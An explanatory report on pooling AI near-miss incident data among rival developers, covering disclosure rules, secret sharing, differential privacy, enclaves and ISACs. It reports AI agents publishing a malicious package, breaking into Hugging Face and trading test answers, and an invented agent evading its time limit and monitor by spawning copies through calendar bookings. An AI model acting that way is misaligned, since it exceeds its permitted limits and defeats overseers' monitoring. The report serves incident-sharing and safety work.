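Suppose six developers, A to F, report 4, 0, 1, 0, 7 and 0 near misses in one quarter. If the steward publishes only the total, 12, developer A can subtract its own 4 and learn that the other five had 8 between them. If A has heard rumours of trouble at E, it may correctly guess that E had most of the 8.

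A minimum cell count gives an unclear answer here. All six developers sent in a figure, which is more than the minimum of five that the UK guidance takes from a 1947 law, but only three had anything to report. The total narrowly passes a dominance rule that the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service set out in 1989. As *Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (1994) describes it, any one respondent had to account for less than 60 percent of a published total, and E accounts for 58 percent. (The old antitrust safety zone had a limit of 25 percent.)

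### The p-percent rule

Unlike these two rules, the p-percent rule accounts for what A already knows. The agency subtracts the two largest contributions from the total and withholds the total if the remainder is less than p percent of the largest. In the example, the remainder is 12 − 7 − 4 = 1. If p is 15, the threshold is 15 percent of 7, or 1.05, so the steward withholds the total. If p is 10, the threshold is 0.7 and the steward can publish the total. The UK guidance uses 10 in its illustration.

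The US Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology derived the rule in its *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005), which US agencies have since revised into a toolkit. The second-largest contributor can estimate the largest one's figure most accurately, because it can subtract the most from the total. It only has to guess the sum of the smaller contributions. The committee assumes that firms can guess each other's figures to within 100 percent, so A would estimate that this sum, which is really 1, is between 0 and 2, and therefore that E's figure is between 6 and 8. That is within about 14 percent of the true figure, which is too close if p is 15 but acceptable if p is 10.

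It is hard to say which value of p suits near misses. Agencies usually apply the p-percent rule to figures such as sales, where a rival might gain from a precise estimate. E would mind A learning that E had far more than its share of near misses, but probably does not care whether A thinks E had 7 or 8. The rule does not directly test whether A could learn that E's share was so high.

Six prominent companies may also know more about each other than the committee assumes. A variant called the pq rule accounts for this. The agency sets q to the percentage within which firms can estimate each other's figures before publication. If news coverage lets A estimate the others' figures to within 50 percent, the remainder of 1 counts as only 0.5, and the steward has to withhold the total even at p = 10.

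A and C can also share their figures, subtract their combined 5 from the total of 12, and get E's exact figure, 7. The committee's formula can allow for two firms working together, and with that setting the steward would withhold the total at any value of p.

The committee advises agencies to keep the value of p secret. In its example, readers use the rest of a table to work out that a withheld figure lies between 80 and 120. If they also know that the agency protects its figures to within 20 percent either way, they can infer that the figure is 100. A steward may struggle to keep p secret if its members help check drafts, as the nine companies did in the SafeOCS pilot.

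### Subtracting one publication from another

Suppose the steward withholds the first quarter's total, then publishes 9, 15 and 11 for the other three quarters and 47 for the year. Anyone can subtract the three published quarters from 47 and get 12. To prevent this, the steward also has to withhold another figure. Statisticians call this complementary suppression.

If it also withholds the second quarter, readers can still work out that the first two quarters together had 21 near misses. This is safe only if 21 also passes the p-percent rule. Suppose E had 6 of the 9 near misses in the second quarter and A had 3. Over the half-year, E had 13, A had 7 and C had 1. The remainder is still 1, but the threshold at p = 10 has risen to 1.3, so the combined figure is even less safe than the first quarter's. The committee writes that this tends to be a problem only when the same respondents contribute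 to both withheld figures. In a group of six members, the same ones will nearly always contribute to both.

A reader can also subtract one group's total from another's. If the steward reports 12 near misses across all six developers and 11 across the five that sell coding agents, the sixth developer had one. The more tables a steward publishes, the more of these comparisons it has to check. Breaking 12 near misses down by type and cause would also leave many cells with one or two firms. For social surveys, the UK guidance suggests that an agency consider dropping a table if it would have to withhold more than 60 percent of it.

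Rounding is simpler. If the steward rounds every total to the nearest 10, the first quarter's 12 becomes 10. A knows only that the true total is between 5 and 14, so the other five had between 1 and 10. But the four quarterly totals would then be 10, 10, 20 and 10, and the third quarter would look twice as bad as the fourth when the real figures were 15 and 11. Adding random noise would distort numbers this small in a similar way.

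Firms might also plant reports. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, collected the views of 23 experts on how to report security incidents involving AI agents. They warn that someone who knows the rules for publishing totals could submit crafted reports and use the published figures to learn about a competitor's incident. Suppose the steward publishes any category with at least three reports. Developer A suspects that a rival's agent has copied itself to an outside server, so it files two invented reports of the same kind. If the category then appears with a count of 3, A knows that there was a real one.

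Counting firms instead of reports makes this harder, because A is one firm however many reports it files. The steward should also count a company and its subsidiaries as one contributor, as British statisticians conventionally do when applying the minimum count.

### Recognising a firm from its story

Other developers learn little from totals about how to prevent an incident. They need an account of what happened, but the details can identify a firm as easily as its name. Suppose a steward published this: "During a security exercise, an AI agent published a malicious software package, and 15 computers installed it." A reader could soon find out that the agent was one of Anthropic's Claude models, because the company disclosed the incident in 2026. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes this case and others that would be just as easy to recognise. In July 2026, for instance,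 OpenAI's agents used a package repository as a message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

If a developer has not disclosed an incident, readers may have nothing to compare the steward's account with. But a journalist, a victim or the developer itself could publish the same details a year later, and the steward cannot then take its account back.

AI agents may also leave traces in public. In September 2026 Reuters covered a report on thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, gave the report's data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the odd names and repeated phrases the agents had used. Within hours he was sharing more sites. A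 volunteer group he belongs to says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

The agents' task was another clue. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers linked the same agents to text-sharing sites where the agents had exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. If a steward's account mentioned that task, anyone who had seen the messages could match the account to them.

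These searches were better at connecting incidents to each other than to a company. Most of the new sites have not been traced to any developer, and much of the volunteers' work has not been independently confirmed. But once somebody ties one incident in a linked group to a developer, the rest become much easier to attribute.

Language models can do some of this matching. *Anonymity at Risk* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) tested whether models could identify people in texts with their names removed. The models often succeeded with Wikipedia pages, but even the best struggled with Swiss court decisions, probably because the public knows much less about most people in court cases. If that is the reason, AI developers are more like the people on Wikipedia, because much is publicly known about them. The experiment also used models from 2023, so its finding that the risk to court decisions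 was minimal is weak evidence about what current models could do.

### One report at three levels of detail

Consider an invented report from which the steward has removed only the developer's name:

> On 14 May, an agent was testing a tax-return assistant and had two hours to finish. It booked 11 meetings on the team's calendar, and the software that prepares for meetings started a new copy of the agent for each one. The agent left instructions for the copies in the meeting descriptions. The monitor read the agent's commands but not the calendar. An engineer noticed the meetings three days later.

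Other developers would still know exactly what to check from a report that doesn't name the developer. They would lose only the chance to ask it questions, such as which calendar software it used. But if only one of the six developers sells a tax-return assistant, a report that mentions one identifies its developer. The date could also identify the developer to someone who remembers it having a strange week in May.

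The steward could generalise the account:

> In the first half of the year, an agent under test evaded its time limit by using an office tool to start new copies of itself. It left them instructions in a text field that the monitor did not read. Staff found out several days later.

This version keeps the main lesson, that a time limit may not work if an agent can schedule its own restart. But another developer might check its email and task lists without thinking of the calendar, and it would not learn that the agent had done this 11 times before anyone noticed. Someone who had already heard about the calendar bookings could still recognise the incident.

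Or the steward could publish only categories:

> Agent exceeded an operating limit. Method: permitted tool. Discovered by: staff. Harm: none.

Nobody could tell from this what to fix. It would still be useful in a large collection, where readers might find, for instance, that staff had discovered most of the incidents that the monitors missed.

Pustozerova and colleagues recommend something like this last version for standard reports. They would avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough that each contains enough reports, because a rare combination can identify an incident by itself. But they want developers to record an agent's messages, reasoning, memory and tool use, because an incident is hard to understand without them. They suggest adjusting the detail to the purpose, so a public report would contain less than one meant for reproducing the incident.

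With only a dozen reports a quarter, even broad categories would often contain a single case. The generalised account seems a better default for a small steward, if the developer checks it before publication. The developer knows what its customers, former employees and business partners have already seen, and the steward may not.

### What a small steward can do

A steward could recruit more members, but this protects the totals only if the new members report near misses. If ten more developers join and report nothing, the remainder in the example is still 1. If six join and report one near miss each, the total rises to 18 and the remainder to 7, which equals E's own figure. Wider membership would also make narratives harder to attribute if the new members do similar work. An incident in the training of a very large model would still narrow the source to the few companies that train such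 models.

The steward could also report over a longer period. If the six developers had 15, 12, 8, 6, 3 and 3 near misses over the year, the remainder would be 20, and the steward could safely publish the total of 47 so long as it published no quarterly figures that undid the protection. But if every quarter looked like the first, the remainder for the year would be 4 and E's total 28, so the remainder would still be 14 percent of E's total. Waiting also gives many more agents a chance to exploit a weakness before developers learn about it.

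The steward could instead release reports to members only. This keeps them from journalists and plaintiffs unless someone leaks them, but it doesn't stop A from subtracting its own figure from a total. The UK guidance treats a business that contributes to a total as a possible intruder, and assumes that it knows its industry well. Members-only release therefore makes more sense for detailed narratives than for totals, and only if members trust each other to use the narratives just for safety, as ASIAS members agree to do.

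Finally, the steward could ask for consent. The 1947 law lets British statisticians publish figures that reveal something about a business if the business agrees in writing. In the example, E's consent would be enough for the steward to publish the total of 12 at p = 15. E could subtract its own 7 and work out that A's figure is between 3 and 5, but that is only within 25 percent of A's true 4. Developers will probably consent more readily to publishing narratives in which their controls worked, so the published cases may give too favourable a picture.

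A developer can also agree to an investigation that names it. After the Hugging Face attack, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent report on the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. Its investigators had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, and OpenAI redacted some figures to protect its intellectual property. Readers could learn much more from this report than from a disguised summary. But the public already knew about the attack, and a developer has much less reason to agree to such a report about a near miss that nobody has heard of.

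## Computing joint statistics without a trusted holder

The rules in the last section limit what a steward publishes, but the steward still has to see every developer's figures to apply them. Someone could steal those figures, or a court might order the steward to hand them over. *Secure multiparty computation* is a cryptographic method that lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs, so nobody has to hold all the data. *Privacy-Preserving Analytics for Smart Meter (AMI) Data* (2025) traces it to a puzzle by the computer scientist Andrew Yao, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing how much they have.

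### Adding numbers that nobody sees

The simplest version is additive secret sharing. Suppose developers A, B and C had 3, 0 and 5 near misses last quarter and want to know only the total. They do all their sums modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. Each developer picks two random numbers from 0 to 99, then works out a third that makes all three add up to the developer's true count. A picks 41 and 27, so it needs 35 to reach 103, which counts as 3. It sends each of the three numbers, called *shares*, to a different server.

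| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum (last two digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 27 | 35 | 3 |
| B | 12 | 60 | 28 | 0 |
| C | 70 | 9 | 26 | 5 |
| Server's total | 23 | 96 | 89 | 8 |

Each server adds up its own column and announces the total. The three totals sum to 208, so the developers had 8 near misses between them.

Server 1 received 41 from A, but A would have been just as likely to send 41 whether it had had no near misses or 60. Even if servers 1 and 2 pool what they received, they know only that two of A's shares add up to 68, and the missing share could be anything. All three would have to collude to discover A's figure. The method assumes they don't, so the developers should choose operators with little in common, such as a university, an insurer and a foreign standards body.

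If one server breaks down, the total is lost. Shares that let any two of the three servers recover the total prevent this, but they also let two dishonest servers expose A. The simple scheme also relies on the servers to add correctly. If server 1 announced 33 instead of 23, the total would be 18 and nobody would notice. More elaborate protocols can catch this, but they require more computation.

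*N-Parties Private Structure and Parameter Learning for Sum-Product Networks* (2025) gives the general definition of secure joint computation. Parties with private inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ compute a function *f* such that (*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ) = *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), and each party receives its own output. The computation is secure if a program given only one party's input and output could simulate everything that party saw during the computation, because the party then cannot have learned anything more from the messages. The outputs can differ, so each developer could learn whether it had more near misses than the median without learning anyone else's position.

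### The Boston wage gap

Boston has used the method for about a decade to study pay. The city wanted to measure its gender and racial wage gaps. Local companies supported the idea but worried about the legal and commercial risks of handing over their payrolls. *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024) reports that the outside organisations that might have held the data also feared lawsuits. Boston University then offered to do the study without anyone else holding the companies' payrolls.

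Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* explains the procedure. Each company adds a huge random number to each of its pay totals. It sends the disguised totals to the university and the random numbers to an independent third party. The third party adds up all the companies' random numbers and gives the university only the sum. The university can then subtract this sum from the sum of the disguised totals to get the combined pay totals. This is secret sharing with two shares instead of three.

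In the version that Lapets, Jansen and colleagues describe in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*, the second party was the Boston Women's Workforce Council, which leads the study. The council and the university could in theory have colluded to read every company's payroll. Himmelsbach and colleagues argue that they never would, because both depend on their reputations and would risk liability. This is reasonable to assume of a university and a council that want the study to continue, but AI developers might want stronger assurance if their secrets were worth more to a rival than payroll data.

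The 2016 report covered 69 companies, according to the Boston Women's Workforce Council's *Gender and Racial Wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers*. Coverage grew to 114 companies in 2017, with 166,705 employees, or about 16 percent of the area's workforce. White women earned 75 cents for every dollar white men earned, black women 52 cents and Hispanic women 49 cents. The gender gap was larger than the federal government had estimated.

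Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports the latest results, from 101 organisations with 125,000 employees. The overall gender pay gap fell from 21 cents in 2023 to 12 cents in 2025, partly because men's pay fell. Neha Gondal, the sociologist who presented the results, said the data could not explain why. An analyst with access to the payrolls might have checked, for instance, whether a few firms that paid men especially well had left the study.

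The project took two years to launch. Himmelsbach and colleagues found that the computing needed few resources and that most of the effort went into explaining the method to companies and making it easy to use. The council also had to decide on its questions before each session, because the university wrote new code for any new measure. A company that made a mistake could resubmit its spreadsheet while the session was open, but afterwards nobody could find and correct the wrong entry.

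In a related study of nine companies' spending in 2018, one company's figure exceeded the software's limit of about 4.3 billion. The researchers fixed the calculation without seeing the figure, though they learned that it exceeded the limit. Massachusetts has since adopted the approach for a law that requires employers with at least 100 staff to file pay data. The statewide platform launched in May 2025, according to Boston University's *From Data to Policy*.

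### Pooling losses from cyberattacks

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a platform called Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement (SCRAM), on which companies pool their losses from cyberattacks and the security failures that caused them. Companies in the Boston study also share sensitive data, but they do not have to describe their failures. Each company using SCRAM sends an encrypted spreadsheet. The platform adds up the spreadsheets without decrypting them, so nobody at MIT sees any single company's figures. Every company then uses its own secret key to help decrypt the totals.

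*SCRAM* (De Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) described the first run. It involved six large companies according to a later paper by some of the same researchers, or seven according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*, which counts 50 incidents. Failures to stop malware, to block unauthorised network ports and to manage logs had each cost the group more than $1 million. Every company said it blocked unauthorised ports, yet attacks through such ports caused many of the largest losses. A company that had suffered one of these attacks might have blamed bad luck or one careless engineer, but the pooled figures showed that others had the same problem.

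A later run had 25 companies, all members of one industry's body for sharing security information. Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, asked them to rate themselves on 22 security measures and to report every incident since January 2021 that had cost more than $5,000. For each incident, a company could name up to five measures that had failed. The companies reported only four incidents in two and a half years, with total losses of $580,000, and attributed $325,000 of this to failures in evaluating employees' security skills.

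The participants had expected much larger losses, and several suspected that mainly careful companies had volunteered. Some companies may also have left incidents out, and no one can tell from the encrypted data which explanation is right. The researchers used these four incidents to build a model that forecasts a company's losses from its security ratings. They fitted its curve to three points, one of them the group's average, so the forecasts are very uncertain.

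The platform has also worked with larger groups. *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (Weitzner, 2024) presents results for 84 participants in a study of municipalities. They scored 96 out of 100 for adopting backups but 44 for incident response. A town's security staff can use these scores to see where they and their peers have the most work left.

### What the answer gives away

SCRAM also revealed how many companies had losses in each of several ranges. In the 25-company run, two companies had lost between $50,000 and $500,000 and a third between $5,000 and $50,000. The researchers needed individual losses for their model, so they subtracted the smaller ones from the total and estimated the largest at about $450,000. A participant could have used its own loss to make a more precise estimate. For example, a company in the higher range that had lost $100,000 could have worked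 out that the other company in that range had lost between $430,000 and $475,000.

Multiparty computation hides the inputs from whoever does the computing, but readers can still infer things about the inputs from the result. In his 2024 MIT thesis, *Advancing SCRAM*, Magrefty treated the SCRAM platform's outputs as a set of mathematical constraints on what each company could have entered. He showed that the outputs revealed sensitive information about individual companies, even without anybody breaking the encryption.

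The servers could test a total before releasing it, for example by applying the p-percent rule to the shares, and announce it only if it passes. Then not even the steward would see a figure that would expose a firm. But if they announce nothing, readers learn that one or two firms probably account for most of the near misses.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy adds random noise to a published statistic so that it reveals little about any one contributor. The amount of noise depends on how much one contributor can change the statistic and on a number called epsilon (ε). A smaller epsilon means more noise and more privacy.

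Suppose six developers had 12 near misses between them in a quarter, and the scheme counts at most five from each. One developer can then change the total by no more than 5. In the standard method, the steward adds noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and is symmetric. Its scale is 5 divided by ε, and its standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 7 when ε is 1.

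The protection guarantees that any total the steward publishes would have been at most *e*^ε times as likely if one developer had reported a different number. When ε is 1, this factor is about 2.7. Suppose a rival thinks it equally likely that developer E had five near misses or none. After seeing the published total, the rival can be at most 73 percent sure of either, even if it knows everyone else's figures.

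But noise of this size makes the total nearly useless. The published figure would differ from the true total of 12 by more than 11 about one time in ten, and it would be below zero about one time in 22. If the true total rose to 20 in the next quarter, readers would have little chance of telling that things had got worse. With 100 developers and a total of 400, the same noise would hardly matter.

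Publishing repeatedly weakens the protection. If the steward releases four quarterly totals, each with an ε of 1, the combined ε for the year is 4, and the rival could become as much as 98 percent sure whether E had five near misses every quarter or none all year. The steward could keep the combined ε at 1 by using 0.25 for each quarter, but the noise in each total would then have a standard deviation of about 28.

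Magrefty also found existing privacy methods inadequate for small groups. One of his alternatives turns each number into a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had more than two incidents, and sometimes replaces a true answer with a random one. This may work for SCRAM's 25 companies, but with six, a couple of random answers could easily change the result.

### Finding out whether two labs have seen the same attack

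Developers sometimes want to find matching entries in their records rather than compute a total. For example, if the same attacker is probing two developers, both would like to know, but neither wants to show the other its list of suspicious accounts. *Private set intersection* lets two parties find the items that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest.

Competitors could try scrambling each item into a code with the same public formula, then comparing the codes. This is unsafe for anything a rival can guess. For example, IPv4, the older and still common type of internet address, has only about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so a rival could scramble all of them and look up the codes.

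A better method also uses secret numbers. Suppose the public formula turns an attacker's address into 5. Lab A raises this to a secret power, 3, and lab B raises it to its own secret power, 7. Both keep only the remainder after dividing by 23, so A gets 10 and B gets 17. They exchange these results, and each repeats its calculation on the number it received. A turns 17 into 14, and B turns 10 into 14. The results match, so both labs know they have seen the same address. Neither can unscramble the other's remaining items without the other's secret power. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can find the power by trial and error.

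The weakness is that either lab can lie about its list. If A suspects that attackers have used a particular trick to get past B's safeguards, it can add the trick to its own list and see whether B's list has it too. Limiting the length of the lists makes this harder by reducing how many guesses a lab can test, but it doesn't stop a lab from testing one good guess.

The match also has to be exact. This works for internet addresses or copies of a malicious file, but an attacker can avoid a match by changing one word in a prompt, and two labs will almost certainly describe the same flaw in a monitor differently. To match flaws, the labs would first need a shared catalogue that gives each kind of flaw a number.

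### Trusted hardware

A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a computer designed so that even the machine's owner cannot see what happens inside. It issues a certificate showing which program it is running. Developers could inspect the program, check the certificate and then send data that only the enclave can decrypt. Unlike the simple secret-sharing scheme, an enclave can run ordinary software, so it could search the text of incident reports.

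*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial that OpenMined, an organisation that works on privacy technology, arranged with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic supplied a model, and the institute supplied code to test it with biology questions. The enclave held both and certified that it had run only the code that both sides had approved. After setup, the test took under two hours.

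The trial showed that a company and a government body could agree on such an arrangement and make it work. But the model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the questions were also public, so nobody had a reason to attack the arrangement.

A determined attacker may be able to infer an enclave's secrets from how long an operation takes or how the processor uses its memory. In 2018 researchers used a processor flaw called Foreshadow to extract the keys that Intel's enclaves used to sign their certificates. Someone with those keys could have forged a certificate for a program that leaked everything. Intel released fixes, but developers who rely on an enclave still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine.

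### What cryptography cannot do

Encryption hides false numbers as well as true ones. If C enters 0 instead of 5, the servers will compute a total of 3 and nobody will know. Software can reject impossible entries, such as a negative number of incidents, but a false zero looks ordinary. An ASRS analyst can at least notice when a story makes no sense. The 25 companies on SCRAM gave themselves an average of 78 percent for their security measures, and Reynolds and colleagues could not inspect the individual ratings or the security behind them.

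The analyst can also telephone the reporter to clear up ambiguities. In SCRAM, two of the four incidents happened at the same company, and the researchers could see only one range of losses for both, so it was unclear how many incidents belonged in each range. Asking the company would have resolved this, but the researchers were not supposed to know which company it was.

Servers also cannot add up narratives, which teach developers more than totals do. More complicated computations can extract more than a sum. For example, Buxbaum, Tassis and colleagues predicted political preferences from the secret-shared browsing data of nearly 8,000 people around the 2024 US presidential election, in *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning on Web Browsing for Public Opinion*. A language model inside an enclave could perhaps read every developer's reports and summarize the lessons, but each developer would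 still have to check the summary for details that could reveal its identity.

Finally, the total means little unless every developer counts incidents the same way. One developer might record the invented agent that restarted itself through 11 calendar bookings as one near miss, and another might record it as 11. A third might not record it at all because no harm resulted. BTS's analysts could reconcile offshore companies' differing records, but with secret sharing each developer has to classify its own incidents before anyone else sees them, so shared definitions matter even more. Reynolds and colleagues call the lack of standard definitions a key challenge in modelling cyber risk.

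### Giving the steward less to hold

A human steward is therefore still necessary, but these methods can reduce how much information the steward holds. Developers could submit their quarterly counts as shares and send the steward narratives only for incidents that others could learn from. If the total for one category rose from 3 to 20, the steward could ask every member for narratives in that category without knowing who had most of the cases. Two developers could use private set intersection to discover that they had seen the same attack, then ask the steward to help them compare details.

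Someone who broke into the steward's computers or subpoenaed the steward would get some narratives but no complete record of any developer's near misses. A court could still try to order all the server operators to hand over their shares, so the operators should routinely delete the shares after each computation.

Cryptography made the Boston study possible when no outside organisation would hold the payroll data. It would probably help six AI developers less, because their totals are hard to publish safely. It would help more if dozens of companies that use AI agents joined the scheme.

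There seems to be no public example of AI developers pooling incident data in this way. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still lists methods for sharing incidents privately among its proposed projects. The software is at least becoming easier to use. *CryptDough* (2026) presents a multiparty computation system meant for data analysts as well as cryptographers, so a steward might need less custom programming than Boston did.

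The developers of the Boston system recommend starting with a small pilot, if necessary with fictitious data. AI developers could separately classify a few invented incidents, then compare their answers openly to find out whether their definitions agree before risking any real data.

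## Sending urgent warnings between rivals: ISACs

A scheme that collects near misses can work slowly. SafeOCS published its figures for 2014 in 2019, and engineers could still learn from them. But if criminals attack one bank in the morning and plan to attack another that afternoon, the second bank needs to know within hours. An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) tries to warn it in time. The center gives members enough information to block the attack, and doesn't need to find out why the first bank was vulnerable.

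Warnings sent through an ISAC are also easier to anonymize than near-miss reports, which are mostly about the reporting firm itself. The useful part of a warning describes the attacker, for instance the internet address of a server or the subject line of a fake email. Other banks can block the address without knowing which bank saw it first.

### How the centers work

ISACs began with Presidential Decision Directive 63, which President Bill Clinton signed in May 1998. It encouraged the companies that run banks, power grids and other essential services to set up a center for collecting and passing on warnings. The directive suggested modeling the center partly on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and giving it no role in regulation or law enforcement. The financial industry opened the first center, now called FS-ISAC, in 1999. More than twenty others followed, including ones for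 health care, electricity and information technology.

Most ISACs are non-profits. They check that applicants belong to the industry, to keep criminals from reading the warnings. Fees pay for analysts, a secure website and practice exercises. They generally rise with a member's size, so a global bank may pay tens of thousands of dollars a year and a small one far less. The center for state and local governments was free while the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) supported it, but began charging after the federal money ended in 2025.

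A member of the financial center can sign a submission or send it anonymously. Other members can question a named member directly, but some firms will report an attack only if nobody can connect them with it.

The sender also chooses a mark from the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that security teams around the world use:

- *Red* means that only the people who receive the warning directly may know its contents.
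- *Amber* lets recipients tell colleagues and clients who need to know. A stricter version, "amber+strict", leaves out the clients.
- *Green* lets them tell others in the same community, such as other security teams, but not the public.
- *Clear* puts no limit on sharing.

A red warning can be too secret to use, because the recipient may not be allowed to tell the technician who would block the address. The marks are also only a convention with no legal force of their own, though a bank that forwards an amber warning to a journalist may lose its membership.

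### One warning, hour by hour

Suppose a fake invoice arrives at a bank. This example is invented, but the steps are typical.

1. At 9:10 an employee opens the attachment, and the bank's security software stops it. An analyst finds that the file was trying to contact an unfamiliar server.
2. At 9:50 the bank sends FS-ISAC the server's address, the email's subject line and a fingerprint of the file (a short code calculated from its contents). It leaves out the employee's name and marks the warning amber.
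3. An analyst at the center checks whether the address belongs to a legitimate business and whether other members have reported it. At 10:15 the center sends an alert by email and in a format that security software can read.
4. A second bank's software blocks the address a few minutes later. Its staff search their records and find that two computers contacted the server at 8:30, so they disconnect both.
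5. At 11:30 the second bank reports another server that the two computers had contacted, and the center updates the alert.

In the third step, the analyst has to decide how long to check a warning before sending it. Thousands of businesses may share one address, and if members' software blocks it automatically, their customers may lose access to services unrelated to the attack. But if the analyst spends a day checking, the attackers may have moved to another server. A center can send the warning early and say how confident it is, much as ASRS sends alerts about hazards it calls "alleged".

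The second bank also needed software that could read the alert and staff who could search its records. A credit union with one computer technician might not act on the same alert until the next day.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The first bank's lawyers might worry about sending the warning at all. Congress tried to reassure them with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It covers companies that share with the federal government or with each other, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), so it can protect a warning that only goes to an ISAC's members. Its main protections are:

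- **Lawsuits.** Nobody can successfully sue a company for sharing a warning in the way the Act allows.
- **Antitrust.** Competitors may exchange warnings without violating antitrust law.
- **Freedom of information.** The government does not have to release what companies send it.
- **Regulators.** The Act restricts their use of shared information, as Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* notes.
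- **Privilege.** Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*, a law firm's summary, adds that the Act has safeguards for legal privilege. A company can share a warning with the government without giving up its right to withhold related documents in court.
- **Monitoring.** A company may watch its own systems for attacks in ways that might otherwise break wiretapping rules, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

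The Act covers only "cyber threat indicators", such as the server's address, and "defensive measures", such as a rule for blocking it. Before sharing, a company has to remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. The Act protects only the sharing, so customers who lose money in the attack can still sue the bank over the security failure.

### Whether the Act is still in force

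Congress originally authorized the Act for ten years. It was in force at the start of December 2026, but only until 11 December. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) cites federal guidance for the dates of the two lapses.

| Period | Status of the protections |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
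| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 11 December 2026 | In force, after a further extension in September |

It is less clear whether the Act protects warnings that companies shared during the lapses. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, an article from the law firm Wiley, describes the February renewal as retroactive to 30 September 2025. If so, a bank that shared a warning in October 2025 is protected, but it could not have known this at the time.

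Each extension has been part of a government spending bill, so the Act depends on disputes unrelated to cybersecurity. At the start of December, the obstacle was a disagreement over funding for a war with Iran, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. The defence bill the House passed in July would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports. But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, has blocked any long extension. He wants any such extension to include a ban on federal officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He will lose the chairmanship in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

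The lapses do not seem to have stopped companies from sharing. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about attacks, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. Daniel mostly deals with companies that already share, so he would be slow to notice those that decided not to start. The lapses were also short, one lasting six weeks and the other three days, and most companies probably expected Congress to renew the Act.

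Daniel thinks the uncertainty deters newcomers, and every member of a new scheme for AI developers would be a newcomer. Companies that send data to SafeOCS do not face this uncertainty, because CIPSEA has no expiry date.

DHS also used to run a council where companies could discuss security with officials under legal protection. Its replacement lacks this protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said that industry leaders had relied on the protection to talk candidly about their weaknesses.

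### Who sends warnings and who only reads them

A member can read an ISAC's warnings without ever sending one. There seems to be no public count of how many members of the financial or health ISACs do this. The best figures come from Automated Indicator Sharing, a free system through which the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) exchanges threat indicators with companies and other agencies. In June 2018, more than two years after the system opened, about 190 organisations outside the federal government were receiving its data, but only six were sending any.

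These numbers understate how many companies benefited, because some of the recipients were ISACs or security firms that passed the data on. But an inspector general's audit found in September 2025 that the number of users had fallen by 65 percent since its peak in 2020. CISA was still working on a strategy to recruit and keep participants.

Auditors have been more favourable about timeliness. In 2023 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies reported that federal agencies had shared threat information in a timely and adequate manner, according to *Implementation of CISA 2015*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. (CISA 2015 is the Act, not the agency.) The inspector general also found barriers to sharing. One was that a useful address may be held in a classified system, so officials have to declassify it before they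 can warn a bank. GAO says that CISA, the agency, planned to make this easier, and that it changed its sharing platform to deal with problems of data quality and timeliness.

These findings are compatible because the inspector general checked whether agencies did what the Act requires. An agency can share an address promptly enough to meet that standard but too late to help a bank whose attackers have already moved to another server.

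One way to get more contributions is to require members to share a minimum amount of information, as the Cyber Threat Alliance does. This works for security companies, which see attacks on their customers every day. An AI developer might go months without seeing a serious attempt to steal its models, so a quota would encourage it to send trivial warnings.

### The AI center that has not opened

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for DHS to set up an AI-ISAC, working with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber director. It would share "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across the country's critical infrastructure. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. It would probably handle warnings about threats such as sophisticated phishing, malware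 that acts on its own and vulnerabilities in AI models.

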